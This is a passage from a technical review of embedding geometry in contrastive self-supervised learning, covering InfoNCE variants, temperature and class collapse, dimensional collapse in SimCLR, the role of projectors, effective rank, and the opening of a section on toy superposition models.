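| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

The encoders that kept more information about the alterations were less accurate on object classes. On ImageNet, class accuracy fell even more in the embeddings themselves, from 57.7% to 26.7%. Losing some factors may therefore be useful, at least when the goal is to read object classes.

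Rusak and colleagues trace the trade-off to the alterations. When they made partners for rendered scenes by changing the true factors, both losses allowed perfect classification, and AnInfoNCE recovered more of the factors. With the usual mixture of alterations, AnInfoNCE's accuracy fell to 84% while InfoNCE's stayed at 100%. No single alteration caused the trade-off on its own. The distribution of partners under the mixture is probably more complicated than a single bump around the original, and none of these theorems covers that case.

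### What a rotation does to probes and dictionaries

Suppose training succeeds completely and every embedding equals Az, where A is an unknown rotation. A probe trained on labels can then work as well on the embeddings as on z. If the direction w reads a factor from z, then Aw reads it from the embedding, because (Aw)·(Az) = w·z, and labelled examples are enough to find Aw. The difference between two group averages, which people often use for steering, rotates with the data.

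Without labels, a uniform distribution on the hypersphere looks the same after any rotation, so the embeddings have no privileged basis. If a sparse autoencoder reaches the lowest possible loss on such data, rotating its dictionary atoms and encoder weights together gives another autoencoder with the same loss. Infinitely many dictionaries are therefore equally good, and the random initialization determines which one training finds. The atoms may still look meaningful to a person, but the distribution gives no reason to prefer them to a rotated set.

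Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) stress in *DSReg* that the same holds for a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. This matters for methods that aim for a Gaussian, such as LeJEPA, discussed later. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that such methods recover the factors linearly under certain conditions. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife. If one coordinate mixes the positions of both, changing that coordinate moves the knife too. The robot's model contains all the information it needs, but not in a form that lets a controller change one thing at a time.

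Zimmermann and colleagues measured the difference on 3DIdent. With no constraint on the embeddings, a linear map recovered 96.4% of the variance, but the average correlation between single coordinates and their best-matching factors was only 0.55. When they confined the embeddings to a box, linear recovery was almost the same, at 96.7%, but the correlation rose to 0.98. Most rotations change a box's orientation, so its edges show where the axes are.

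Other methods can also supply the missing information about the axes. Rusak and colleagues prove that AnInfoNCE mixes only factors that vary equally between partners, so if all the factors vary by different amounts, each gets its own coordinate, up to sign. Zheng and colleagues choose the rotation in which each coordinate affects as few parts of an observation as possible. They prove that this isolates every factor if no two factors affect exactly the same parts and certain accidental cancellations do not occur. Requiring embeddings to be non-negative can also fix the axes, as described in the section on non-negative contrastive learning.

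In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) propose recovering factors in two steps. Training recovers them up to a linear map, and sparse coding then finds the individual factors. Sparse coding relies on each input having only a few active factors. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) call factors that are uniform on a hypersphere incompatible with sparsity, since almost every coordinate of a typical point on a sphere is nonzero. Dictionaries extracted from uniform embeddings therefore seem unlikely to recover the individual factors.

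### Sparse vectors that look uniform

The symmetry argument requires exact uniformity, but real embeddings are only approximately uniform. We can calculate how close to uniform an embedding can be while still containing a sparse structure. The calculation below is original to this report and uses invented data.

With 32,000 random unit atoms in 768 dimensions, we can make an embedding by adding 8 randomly chosen atoms with equal weights and rescaling the sum to length 1. Two such embeddings share an atom with a probability of about 8 × 8/32,000, or 0.2%. Their cosine averages 0 if they share no atoms, as for any two random vectors, and 1/8, or 0.125, if they share one.

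For unit vectors, the uniformity loss at t = 2 equals −4 + log E[exp(4c)], where c is the cosine of a pair. Perfect uniformity gives −3.990. A shared atom multiplies a pair's contribution to the average by about e^0.5, or 1.65. Only 0.2% of pairs share an atom, so the average rises by 0.13% and the loss by about 0.0013. If all the embeddings collapsed to a single point, the loss would rise by 3.99. An estimate from a batch of 256 embeddings has a sampling error of about 0.0008, so one batch would hardly reveal the 0.0013 rise.

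Yet anyone who has the dictionary can easily identify an embedding's atoms. Each embedding has a cosine of about 0.35 with each of its own 8 atoms, while its cosines with the other 31,992 have a standard deviation of 0.036. Picking every atom with a cosine above 0.22 finds exactly the right eight for more than 99.9% of embeddings. Two different sets of 8 atoms never give the same vector, because any 16 atoms are linearly independent. This meets Zhou and Klindt's requirement that no two different sums of k atoms coincide. Their point about incompatibility still stands, but it concerns the factors. In this example, the list of 32,000 weights is sparse, and its compression into 768 coordinates is nearly uniform.

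Someone without the dictionary would have to learn it from the embeddings, which is harder. The rare close pairs provide clues, since about four in five pairs with a cosine above 0.125 share an atom. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) makes the related point that when two sets of embeddings differ by a rotation, means and covariances cannot reveal the rotation, but finer structure in a finite world can. Random atoms are also a favourable case because their coherence is low. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn meet the conditions for unique codes.

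The example also treats all features as equally rare, but common features raise the loss much more. A feature present in a fraction p of the embeddings is shared by a fraction p² of the pairs. At the same strength as before, an atom present in a tenth of the embeddings would alone raise the loss by about 0.0065, five times as much as the 32,000 rare atoms together. An atom present in half of them would raise it by about 0.15. Rare features therefore barely affect a uniformity loss, but training can lower the loss noticeably by weakening common ones.

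## Temperature in image encoders: even spread against clusters

Clusters make classes easy to find but raise the uniformity loss, and how much an image encoder clusters its features or spreads them evenly depends heavily on the temperature. This is true even though, by Wang and Isola's theorem, perfectly aligned and uniform encoders minimise InfoNCE at every fixed temperature. *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) also concludes, from a different theory, that temperature does not change the final target of training. Real encoders stop well short of the theoretical ideal, however, and temperature affects which inputs they separate during training.

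### Which negatives the loss pushes hardest

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, calculated how strongly InfoNCE acts on each pair. Let sⱼ be the cosine between an input and its j-th negative, and let Pⱼ be exp(sⱼ/τ) divided by the loss's whole denominator. The gradient is Pⱼ/τ for that negative and −(1/τ) Σₖ Pₖ for the partner, where the sum runs over all negatives. The pull on the partner therefore equals all the pushes combined, and negative j receives the share

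rⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ).

If two negatives have cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 to the anchor, the loss pushes the nearer one away exp(0.5/τ) times as hard as the other, where τ is the temperature. This ratio is about 1,265 at a temperature of 0.07 and about 5 at 0.3.

Each negative's share of the push also depends on the number of distant negatives. Suppose an input in 128 dimensions has one negative at a cosine of 0.8 and 4,095 others in random directions. The near neighbour receives about 91% of the total push at a temperature of 0.07, but only 0.3% at 0.3. In a photograph collection, that neighbour may well show the same kind of object as the input.

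As τ approaches zero, the nearest negative becomes the only one that affects the loss, and a model that Wang and Liu trained with this limiting loss learned nothing useful. As τ grows without bound, all negatives are repelled equally, and the loss reduces to a weighted sum of cosines. This sum can be the same whether the features are spread evenly or gathered in two opposite clusters. Training with it on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, gave an accuracy of only 48.1%.

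### Accuracy, uniformity and same-class similarity

Wang and Liu trained encoders without labels on ImageNet-100 at various temperatures, then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen representations. They also measured uniformity and "tolerance", the average cosine between embeddings of the same class. Their uniformity score is the uniformity loss with its sign reversed, so a higher score means a more even spread. A perfectly even spread in 128 dimensions would score about 3.94.

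| Negatives | Temperature | Accuracy | Uniformity | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.07 | 71.5% | 3.92 | 0.09 |
| All | 0.3 | 75.1% | 3.69 | 0.38 |
| All | 0.7 | 69.0% | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| All | 1.0 | 63.6% | 3.08 | 0.46 |
| Hard only | 0.07 | 68.3% | 3.93 | 0.07 |
| Hard only | 0.3 | 74.2% | 3.93 | 0.10 |
| Hard only | 0.7 | 74.7% | 3.93 | 0.12 |
| Hard only | 1.0 | 74.3% | 3.92 | 0.13 |

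With all negatives, accuracy peaks at a moderate temperature. In a finer sweep in the paper's supplement, the peak is 75.4% at a temperature of 0.2. The supplement also lists 65.5% instead of 63.6% for a temperature of 1.0, so a two-point gap between single runs means little.

Wang and Liu call this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. They argue that a low temperature breaks up natural groups by pushing similar images apart, while a high one leaves the embeddings too crowded to separate. The figures support the claim about high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0, the average inside the uniformity loss is 2.5 times what perpendicular pairs would give. Only 1% of pairs share a class, and even if these all coincided, they would contribute 0.55 of the 2.5. Most of the crowding must therefore be between different classes.

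In Wang and Liu's hard-negative runs, near-maximal uniformity was evidently compatible with good accuracy. These runs kept only the 4,095 negatives most similar to each input, about 3.4% of the training images. At temperatures of 0.3 and above, accuracy stayed near 74%, although the embeddings were at least as uniform as those from the ordinary loss at 0.07, where accuracy was 71.5%.

The difference may come from which neighbours the loss pushes away from each image. At a temperature of 0.07, the repulsion concentrates on the very nearest images. At higher temperatures, the hard-negative loss spreads it over thousands of fairly near ones. ImageNet-100 has only about 1,200 images per class, so at least two thirds of those neighbours must belong to other classes. Wang and Liu did not test this explanation.

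A tolerance of 0.13 also reflects more class structure than it seems to. If same-class embeddings have an average cosine of 0.13, their mean has a length of about √0.13, or 0.36, and each embedding has an average cosine of 0.36 with the direction of that mean. The cosine with a random direction in 128 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.09. A linear classifier can use this difference even when individual pairs look almost unrelated.

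### What clusters cost

The price of clustering depends mainly on the number of clusters. Suppose the embeddings form k equally large clusters, each a single point, at right angles to each other. One pair in k coincides and contributes 1 to the average inside the uniformity loss, while every other pair contributes e⁻⁴. At t = 2, the loss is

log[1/k + (1 − 1/k)e⁻⁴],

which is about −2.15 for k = 10 and −3.57 for k = 100. Compared with an even spread in 128 dimensions, ten clusters cost 1.79 and a hundred cost 0.37. A thousand clusters in a thousand dimensions would cost only 0.04.

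Loose clusters raise the uniformity loss even less. Suppose 100 classes have perpendicular central directions in 128 dimensions, and the embeddings scatter randomly around them so that same-class pairs have an average cosine of 0.38. The uniformity loss is then about −3.91. This arrangement would combine the tolerance that Wang and Liu measured at a temperature of 0.3 with roughly the uniformity they measured at 0.07. With this many classes, then, geometry alone does not force the trade-off they found between uniformity and tolerance. Real classes also resemble each other, as dog breeds do, and placing similar breeds close together raises the loss too.

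### Supervised training and class collapse

Labels make it possible to go to the opposite extreme. In supervised contrastive learning, all images of a class are partners, so the loss pulls every cat towards every other cat. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that the loss is lowest exactly when each class shrinks to a single point and the K points form the corners of a regular simplex. The corners ζ₁, …, ζ_K have length 1, sum to zero and share one cosine c, so

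0 = ‖ζ₁ + … + ζ_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)c,

and c = −1/(K − 1). This is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.01 for a hundred. The theorem requires equally large classes, at most one more class than there are dimensions, and an encoder that can place points anywhere.

The best arrangement for a batch depends on how many images of each class it contains, so the proof has to account for batch composition. Graf and colleagues group the loss terms by the number of same-class images in a batch and bound each group from below by a sum of dot products. If the classes are the same size, these sums are smallest when every class has collapsed to a single point and the embeddings average to zero.

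Collapse erases any concept that varies within a class. If all cats have the same embedding, no probe can tell an indoor cat from an outdoor one, and a sparse autoencoder has only K different vectors to learn from, one per class. A probe for "indoors" may still appear to work. If a collection is half cats and half dogs, with 80% of the cats and 20% of the dogs indoors, the probe can be right 80% of the time from species alone. The simplex also removes relations between classes, since it puts cats as far from dogs as from lorries.

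Trained networks only approach this state. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a full simplex would spread the class means evenly over 99 dimensions. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues measured 66.7 effective dimensions after supervised contrastive training (*Neural Collapse by Design*, 2026). Some networks cannot reach the simplex. Graf and colleagues point out that a standard ResNet's outputs are never negative, so no two of its class means can be more than 90 degrees apart.

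*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) studies mixtures of the supervised contrastive loss and the ordinary contrastive loss, which pairs only copies of the same image. Given enough dimensions, every optimal arrangement lies on a path from collapsed classes to embeddings that are all equally far apart. Along this path, the variance within classes and the variance between them add up to 1, so more spread within classes leaves less separation between them. When the two losses have equal weight, classes keep some internal spread only if the temperature is below about 0.46 for ten classes or 0.22 for a hundred.

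To test how this spread affects accuracy on other datasets, Lee and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet-100 at a temperature of 0.1 and tested linear classifiers on 11 other datasets. With the supervised loss alone, within-class variance was 0.014 and average accuracy was 68.0%. Weighting the supervised and label-free losses equally raised the variance to 0.133 and accuracy to 69.1%. With the label-free loss alone, the variance was 0.83 and accuracy was 63.1%. The supervised-only encoder did so well despite its nearly collapsed classes partly because the classifiers used the representation before the projector, while the variance was measured on the embeddings after it.

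Other results suggest that near-collapse need not ruin transfer. Koromilas and colleagues designed a supervised loss that brings class means closer to the simplex than does cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Models trained with it scored an average of 70.7 on eight new datasets, against 67.0 for cross-entropy. They acknowledge that collapsed representations may still struggle to separate subclasses within a training class, a problem that tests on new datasets may not reveal. Lee and colleagues cite *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) as evidence that a bias of gradient descent can cause subclasses to collapse, although that analysis covers a contrastive loss that is rarely used in practice.

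### Different temperatures for different groups

Training can use several temperatures when no single one suits every purpose. In *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data*, Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues (2023) alternate between high and low temperatures on datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones. High temperatures favour features that groups share, which help with common classes, while low temperatures favour the details needed for rare classes. *MM-TS* (2026) extends the idea to paired data, such as images and text, and gives larger clusters higher temperatures. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses a separate embedding for each level of a hierarchy, with a low temperature for subclasses and a higher one for the broader classes above them.

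In *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the dilemma to a fixed temperature. Early in training, near neighbours are often unrelated images that the encoder can't yet tell apart, so a low temperature is useful. Later, more of them are actually similar, so the method raises the temperature as the average cosine between partners increases.

A fixed temperature may act differently on different classes. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) studies a method that compares inputs with whole class distributions. The paper shows that the method's effective scale depends on the shape of each distribution. Equalising the scales improved linear readout on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every degree of imbalance tested.

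How much temperature matters also depends on the measurement. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that retrieval needs only the right item to rank first, while clustering depends on actual distances. That paper studies the gap between images and text, which the CLIP section covers. In *Semantic Compression via Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), higher temperatures increased the variance between groups relative to the variance within them. *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model for Institution-Specific HCC Classification* (2026) reports clearer clusters of liver-cancer scans at higher starting temperatures, but the evidence is mainly visual inspection of plots.

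Linear probes can be much less sensitive to temperature. On six large time-series datasets, *Learning by Shifting* (2026) found that probe accuracy changed by less than half a point between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, while nearest-neighbour classification benefited from higher temperatures. The paper argues that low temperatures produce tight, linearly separable clusters but distort the neighbourhoods around them, which is nearly the reverse of Wang and Liu's explanation. Wang and Liu's ImageNet-100 result may therefore not carry over to other kinds of data.

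### Clusters of inputs and clusters of directions

All these temperature experiments concern clusters of inputs. Feature directions can also cluster, but one kind of clustering can occur without the other. In a collapsed simplex, the inputs are as tightly clustered as possible, while the class directions are as far apart as K directions can be.

In *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting*, Tang, Wang and Chen (2025) train a network on several groups of classes, one after another, and give each group its own region of the sphere. They prove that if embeddings of different classes within a group must have a cosine of at least q, each class still collapses to a point, and the points form a smaller simplex in which every pair has a cosine of exactly q. With q = 0.5, class directions in the same group are only 60 degrees apart, so steering an embedding towards one class also moves it towards the others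 in the group.

In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how clustered directions affect explanations. Their networks identify a bird by comparing patches of the photograph with several learned vectors per species, ideally one for the head, one for a wing and so on. They argue that as ordinary classification training pulls a species' features towards their mean, these vectors all turn towards that mean and end up marking the same patch. They therefore force each species' vectors to stay at right angles to one another. On a set of 200 bird species, removing this constraint lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 85.2%. It also lowered a consistency score, which measures how reliably each vector marks the same body part, from 76.8 to 65.0.

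## SimCLR: dimensions lost despite repulsion

Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that SimCLR's embeddings don't use every available dimension, even though its loss pushes different images apart. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with the usual negatives and 128-dimensional embeddings, and then embedded the validation images. The embeddings hardly varied along a number of directions. This is dimensional collapse, in which vectors occupy far fewer dimensions than they have. Negatives do prevent complete collapse, in which every image gets the same embedding.

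### Counting the dimensions in use

Checking the coordinates one at a time can miss the problem. If two coordinates are always equal, both vary, yet together they trace only a line. Jing and colleagues therefore computed the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ,

where z₁ to z_N are the embeddings and z̄ is their mean. The singular values of C are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The first direction has the largest variance of all, the second has the largest among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. For two equal coordinates with variance v, the singular values are 2v and 0. Perfectly uniform embeddings in 128 dimensions would have 128 singular values of 1/128 each. SimCLR's, plotted on a logarithmic scale, drop steeply at the end.

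Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, condense such a spectrum into one number, the effective rank. They take the singular values of the matrix of embeddings itself, divide each by their sum to get p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ).

If 64 singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 64. For centred embeddings, the singular values are proportional to standard deviations, so weak directions count for more than their share of the variance. With 64 directions at a standard deviation of 1 and another 64 at 0.1, the effective rank is 87, although the weaker 64 account for only 1% of the variance.

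### How little the repulsion gains from extra dimensions

If the embeddings are spread uniformly over only r of the available dimensions, the cosine c of a random pair is roughly normal with variance 1/r, and the average of exp(4c) is about exp(8/r). The earlier approximation for the uniformity loss at t = 2 then holds with r in place of the full number of dimensions:

−4 + 8/r,

which is −3.94 for 128 dimensions, −3.88 for 64 and −3.75 for 32. Losing half the dimensions costs 0.06, while complete collapse costs 3.94. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, the loss stayed almost the same even when they set 80% of the coordinates to zero.

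A small improvement in alignment can offset the higher repulsion loss from using fewer dimensions. At a temperature of 0.1, going from 128 dimensions to 64 raises the repulsion term of InfoNCE by 0.38, but an increase of 0.038 in the average cosine between partners keeps the total loss the same. An encoder can easily achieve that increase by dropping directions in which two copies of the same photograph differ.

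### Alterations that outweigh the data

Jing and colleagues worked out this effect for a network with a single linear layer, z = Wx. The altered copy x′ of an input x is x plus random noise, and the loss is InfoNCE with squared distances in place of cosines. If training takes infinitely small steps, the weights change according to

dW/dt = WX, where X = C_data − C_alt.

Both matrices are weighted covariances. C_data sums (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ over pairs of different inputs, and C_alt sums (xᵢ′ − xᵢ)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)ᵀ over inputs and their copies. The weights come from the loss and are larger for inputs whose copies the network does not yet distinguish well from negatives.

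If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0)exp(Xt). Each eigenvector of X is a direction in the input, and the weights along it evolve independently. They grow if the data vary more than the alterations along that direction and shrink if the data vary less. If the data contribute 1 and the alterations 0.5, the weights grow at a rate of 0.5 and are 12 times as large after five units of time. If the alterations contribute 2 instead, the rate is −1 and the weights shrink to 0.7% of their initial size in the same time.

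Jing and colleagues confirmed the prediction in a simulation with a 16 × 16 weight matrix. The data varied equally in all 16 dimensions, and the noise affected only eight. When the noise was strong enough, singular values of the weight matrix vanished. Similarly, in the experiments on unequal alterations in the section on factors, ordinary InfoNCE recovered almost nothing about the factors that varied most between partners. "Strong" is harder to define in real networks, because a nonlinear encoder may be able to undo an alteration that a single layer cannot.

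### Stacked layers and slow starters

Collapse also occurs when the alterations are mild. A single linear layer keeps all its dimensions in that case, but two layers, z = W₂W₁x, do not use them equally. The equations become

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀW₂W₁X and dW₂/dt = W₂W₁XW₁ᵀ,

so each layer's growth depends on the current size of the other. Jing and colleagues prove that the layers gradually align, meaning that the directions W₁ stretches most in its output are the ones W₂ stretches most in its input. Each matched pair of singular values, σ₁ from the first layer and σ₂ from the second, then follows

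dσ₁/dt = a σ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = a σ₂σ₁²,

where a is positive and measures how far the data outweigh the alterations along that direction.

Large values therefore grow disproportionately fast. With a = 1, if one direction starts at σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.2 and another at 0.1, then after 12 units of time the first reaches 1.0 and the second only 0.115. If the data vary equally in both directions, the ratio of their embedding variances rises from 16 to about 5,800. In a single layer, both values would grow by the same factor, so the ratio would not change.

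No direction shrinks in this example, but the second grows more slowly. Because SimCLR scales embeddings to length 1, a direction that is tiny relative to the others ends up with almost no variance. The second direction may never catch up, because the weights in X shrink as the network learns to identify partners, which slows all growth.

In simulations with 16 × 16 matrices, the few smallest singular values stayed far below the rest. Adding layers made the collapse worse, and inserting a standard nonlinearity between them made little difference. The proof covers only linear layers without length scaling.

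*Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) proposes overshooting repulsion as another cause of lost dimensions. In its demonstration, a learning rate of 1 made the embeddings collapse into a single dimension instead of spreading out. The paper's remedy is an upper limit on the learning rate.

### What the projector does

The collapse described so far affects the embeddings, which SimCLR discards after training. To study the representations one step earlier, Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with and without a projector and compared the spectra of these 2,048-dimensional vectors. The representations collapsed without a projector but kept far more of their dimensions with one. They also tried several replacements for the projector and measured how well a linear probe could predict ImageNet classes from the resulting representations.

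| Between the encoder and the loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear projector, two layers | 66.5% |
| First coordinates only (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Fixed low-rank linear map | 62.3% |
| Trainable linear projector | 61.1% |
| Trainable diagonal map | 60.2% |
| Trainable orthogonal map | 52.2% |
| Nothing | 51.5% |

An orthogonal projector leaves every cosine unchanged and, as expected, performs like having no projector. The projectors that help are those that can weaken or remove some directions. Their success suggests that the loss reduces the number of dimensions used by whichever layer it acts on, and that a projector protects the encoder by undergoing this reduction in its place.

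DirectCLR, the method that Jing and colleagues propose, applies the loss to only the first few coordinates of the representation. The other coordinates still carry information because a shortcut connection copies them from an earlier layer that the loss trains. A probe restricted to the coordinates used in the loss reached only 47.9% accuracy. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain why a nonlinear projector performs even better.

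Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, locate the loss of rank more precisely by comparing singular value spectra on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Removing the projector sharply lowered the singular values of the encoder's last layer but hardly changed those of the layer before it. With a projector, the low values appeared in the projector's last layer.

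Manna and colleagues start their explanation from a linear layer h = Wx. The variance of h along a unit direction p is (Wᵀp)ᵀ Cov(x) (Wᵀp). If x varies in every direction, this variance can be zero only when Wᵀp is zero, so the weights alone must be responsible. The argument is weaker in practice because they also report that the input to the last layer is very uneven, so low variance in the output may come from low variance in the input.

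They add the penalty ‖WWᵀ − I‖² to the last layer only, which pushes its singular values towards 1. On ImageNet-100, this raised the nearest-neighbour accuracy of SimCLR without a projector from 45.82% to 46.82%, while WeRank, a similar penalty on the whole encoder, reduced it to 44.68%. On CIFAR-100, the last-layer penalty raised accuracy from 52.8% to 53.1% without a projector and from 56.3% to 57.5% with one.

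These gains are too small to support the claim that preserving rank in the last layer is the projector's main contribution. On CIFAR-100, adding a projector improves results by 3.5 points, and the penalty recovers only 0.3 of them. On CIFAR-10, the penalty recovers 0.6 of the projector's 1.6 points.

*Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) gives another account. It derives bounds on accuracy in later tasks and concludes that a good projector filters out whatever the contrastive loss does not need. The encoder can then keep that information. This fits the rotation experiment in the first section, where the projector had removed information about how far an image was turned. The two accounts are compatible, since an embedding that drops directions also drops whatever varied along them.

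### Losses that penalise lost dimensions

Fang and colleagues propose a replacement for the uniformity loss that does respond to collapse. They treat the embeddings as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ and measure its Wasserstein distance, the cost of moving one distribution onto another, from a Gaussian with variance 1/m in each of m dimensions. That target closely resembles the uniform distribution on the hypersphere when m is large. The distance is

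W₂ = √( ‖μ‖² + 1 + tr Σ − (2/√m) tr Σ^(1/2) ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For embeddings spread evenly over r of the m dimensions, it reduces to √(2 − 2√(r/m)). This is 0 when all dimensions are in use, 0.77 for half of them and 1 for a quarter, on a scale that ends at 1.41 for complete collapse.

On CIFAR-10, SimCLR's 256-dimensional embeddings had a W₂ of 1.04, about what an even spread over 54 dimensions would give. Adding W₂ to the loss helped most where collapse was severe. It raised MoCo-v2's CIFAR-100 accuracy from 60.3% to 63.7%, whereas adding the uniformity loss raised it to 61.2%. Adding W₂ also made alignment worse.

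Decorrelation losses address the same problem by acting on coordinates. Barlow Twins pushes the matrix of correlations between the coordinates of one set of copies and those of their partners towards the identity, so that each coordinate matches across the two copies and is uncorrelated with the others. VICReg keeps the variance of every coordinate above a threshold and pushes the covariances between coordinates towards zero. Neither method uses negatives, and neither repels concepts, because a coordinate need not represent a concept. On CIFAR-100, Barlow Twins had a W₂ of only 0.23, and adding Fang and colleagues' term improved its accuracy by 0.3 points. Barlow Twins still depends on a projector. When Manna and colleagues removed it, the encoder collapsed even more than SimCLR's.

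Explicit terms of this kind seem to keep rank steadier than negatives alone do. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), contrastive runs started at a higher effective rank than unregularised runs without negatives, but their rank did not stabilise. An explicit regulariser usually kept the rank within a healthy range. One exception involved SIGReg, LeJEPA's regulariser, which has difficulty with low rank (see the section on LeJEPA).

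In *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025) represent each image as a distribution over embeddings and penalise each distribution for differing from the uniform distribution. They report less collapse, but the penalty also encourages noise in every coordinate, so the sampled embeddings can have a fuller spectrum without holding more information.

### Whether full rank is desirable

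The usual argument for full rank comes from Cover's 1965 theorem, which implies that points in more dimensions are easier to separate with a plane. Garrido and colleagues tested the idea on 110 models trained with five methods, including SimCLR, VICReg and DINO. Within a method, models with higher effective rank in their embeddings generally had better probe accuracy on their representations. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and warn against using it to compare different methods. On car photographs, VICReg's most accurate model did not have the highest rank.

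Effective rank is also an unreliable guide to performance in comparisons across methods. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) measured 260 vision models on six datasets and found rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.46 between effective rank and linear-probe accuracy. A measure of departure from uniformity predicted probe accuracy no better, but it did better for nearest-neighbour classification, where more uniform representations were more accurate on all six datasets. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026), the models with the highest effective rank were not consistently the best at detecting disease.

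Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the data can vary, even along a curved surface. Arputharaj and colleagues found that it was a better predictor of accuracy, but in the opposite direction, with more accurate models tending to have lower intrinsic dimension. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IdEst*, found the same in 33 models, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. They also used low intrinsic dimension to choose training settings without labels. For I-JEPA, which learns to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image, this gave a model with 66.4% accuracy, compared with 61.9% when they chose by effective rank. For VICReg, choosing by effective rank gave higher accuracy, at 69.1% compared with 65.5%.

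Features can have high rank and low intrinsic dimension at the same time. One example is a closed curve in 128 dimensions with coordinates cos s, sin s, cos 2s, sin 2s, up to cos 64s and sin 64s, all divided by 8. Every point on it has length 1, and each coordinate has variance 1/128. The curve therefore has maximum rank and a W₂ of zero, even though a single number s determines every point. A good encoder may similarly bend a few kinds of variation through many dimensions. Mordacq and colleagues suggest that a large gap between rank and intrinsic dimension may indicate such curvature.

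Full rank also doesn't require equal variance in every direction. Manna and colleagues argue that pushing the whole encoder to stretch all directions equally prevents it from emphasising those that matter for meaning, which would explain why WeRank lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100. A network that only has to tell ten classes apart needs no more than nine dimensions, enough for a simplex with one vertex per class.

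### Probing, extracting and steering in fewer dimensions

A probe cannot read anything from a direction with no variance. Steering along that direction moves a representation to a point where no real input lies, and later layers were not trained on such points. Both problems are smaller for SimCLR than the spectrum of its embeddings suggests, because people normally study the representation before the projector, and the projector protects it from losing dimensions.

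The experiments above tested only one of these consequences, the effect on reading classes with linear probes and nearest neighbours. Jing and colleagues' drop in accuracy from 66.5% to 51.5% without a projector is suggestive, but removing a projector changes more than the rank. Manna and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect when they trained SimCLR without a projector and fixed 312 of the encoder's 512 output coordinates at zero. Accuracy fell only slightly on the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10, from 84.5% to 83.2%, and fell more on the hundred narrower classes of CIFAR-100, from 52.8% to 49.4%.

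Directions that are weak but not lost are probably a bigger problem for a sparse autoencoder than for a probe. A probe can give a weak signal a large weight, which works if the noise along that direction is equally weak. The autoencoder's training loss includes squared reconstruction error, and in the two-layer example above, ignoring the slower direction would add less than 0.02% of the total variance to that error. The autoencoder's dictionary could therefore miss a concept stored in that direction, even if a probe can still find it.

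The remaining concepts must also fit into fewer dimensions. In the first section's example of eight active features, interference doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 when the number of usable dimensions falls from 768 to 192, and steering along one feature disturbs the others more.

Fewer dimensions could still make a representation easier to describe, since there are fewer perpendicular directions to inspect. But the directions with the most variance may not correspond to concepts, and the number of dimensions is a poor guide to the number of features. Superposition allows more features than dimensions, while the closed curve spans 128 dimensions but encodes only one quantity.

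## Toy models and dictionaries: repulsion between feature directions

Feature directions can push each other apart even when the training loss has no explicit term for the angles between them. Elhage and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a toy network simple enough to analyse largely by hand. Other researchers have since added such repulsion to the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders.

### More features than dimensions

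The toy model starts from n invented features. Feature i has a value xᵢ, which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list of values x by a matrix W. This gives a vector h = Wx with only m coordinates, where m is smaller than n. It then tries to rebuild the original list as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned vector of biases. Column i of W is the feature direction Wᵢ, so output i before the ReLU is the dot product of h and Wᵢ plus the bias bᵢ. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

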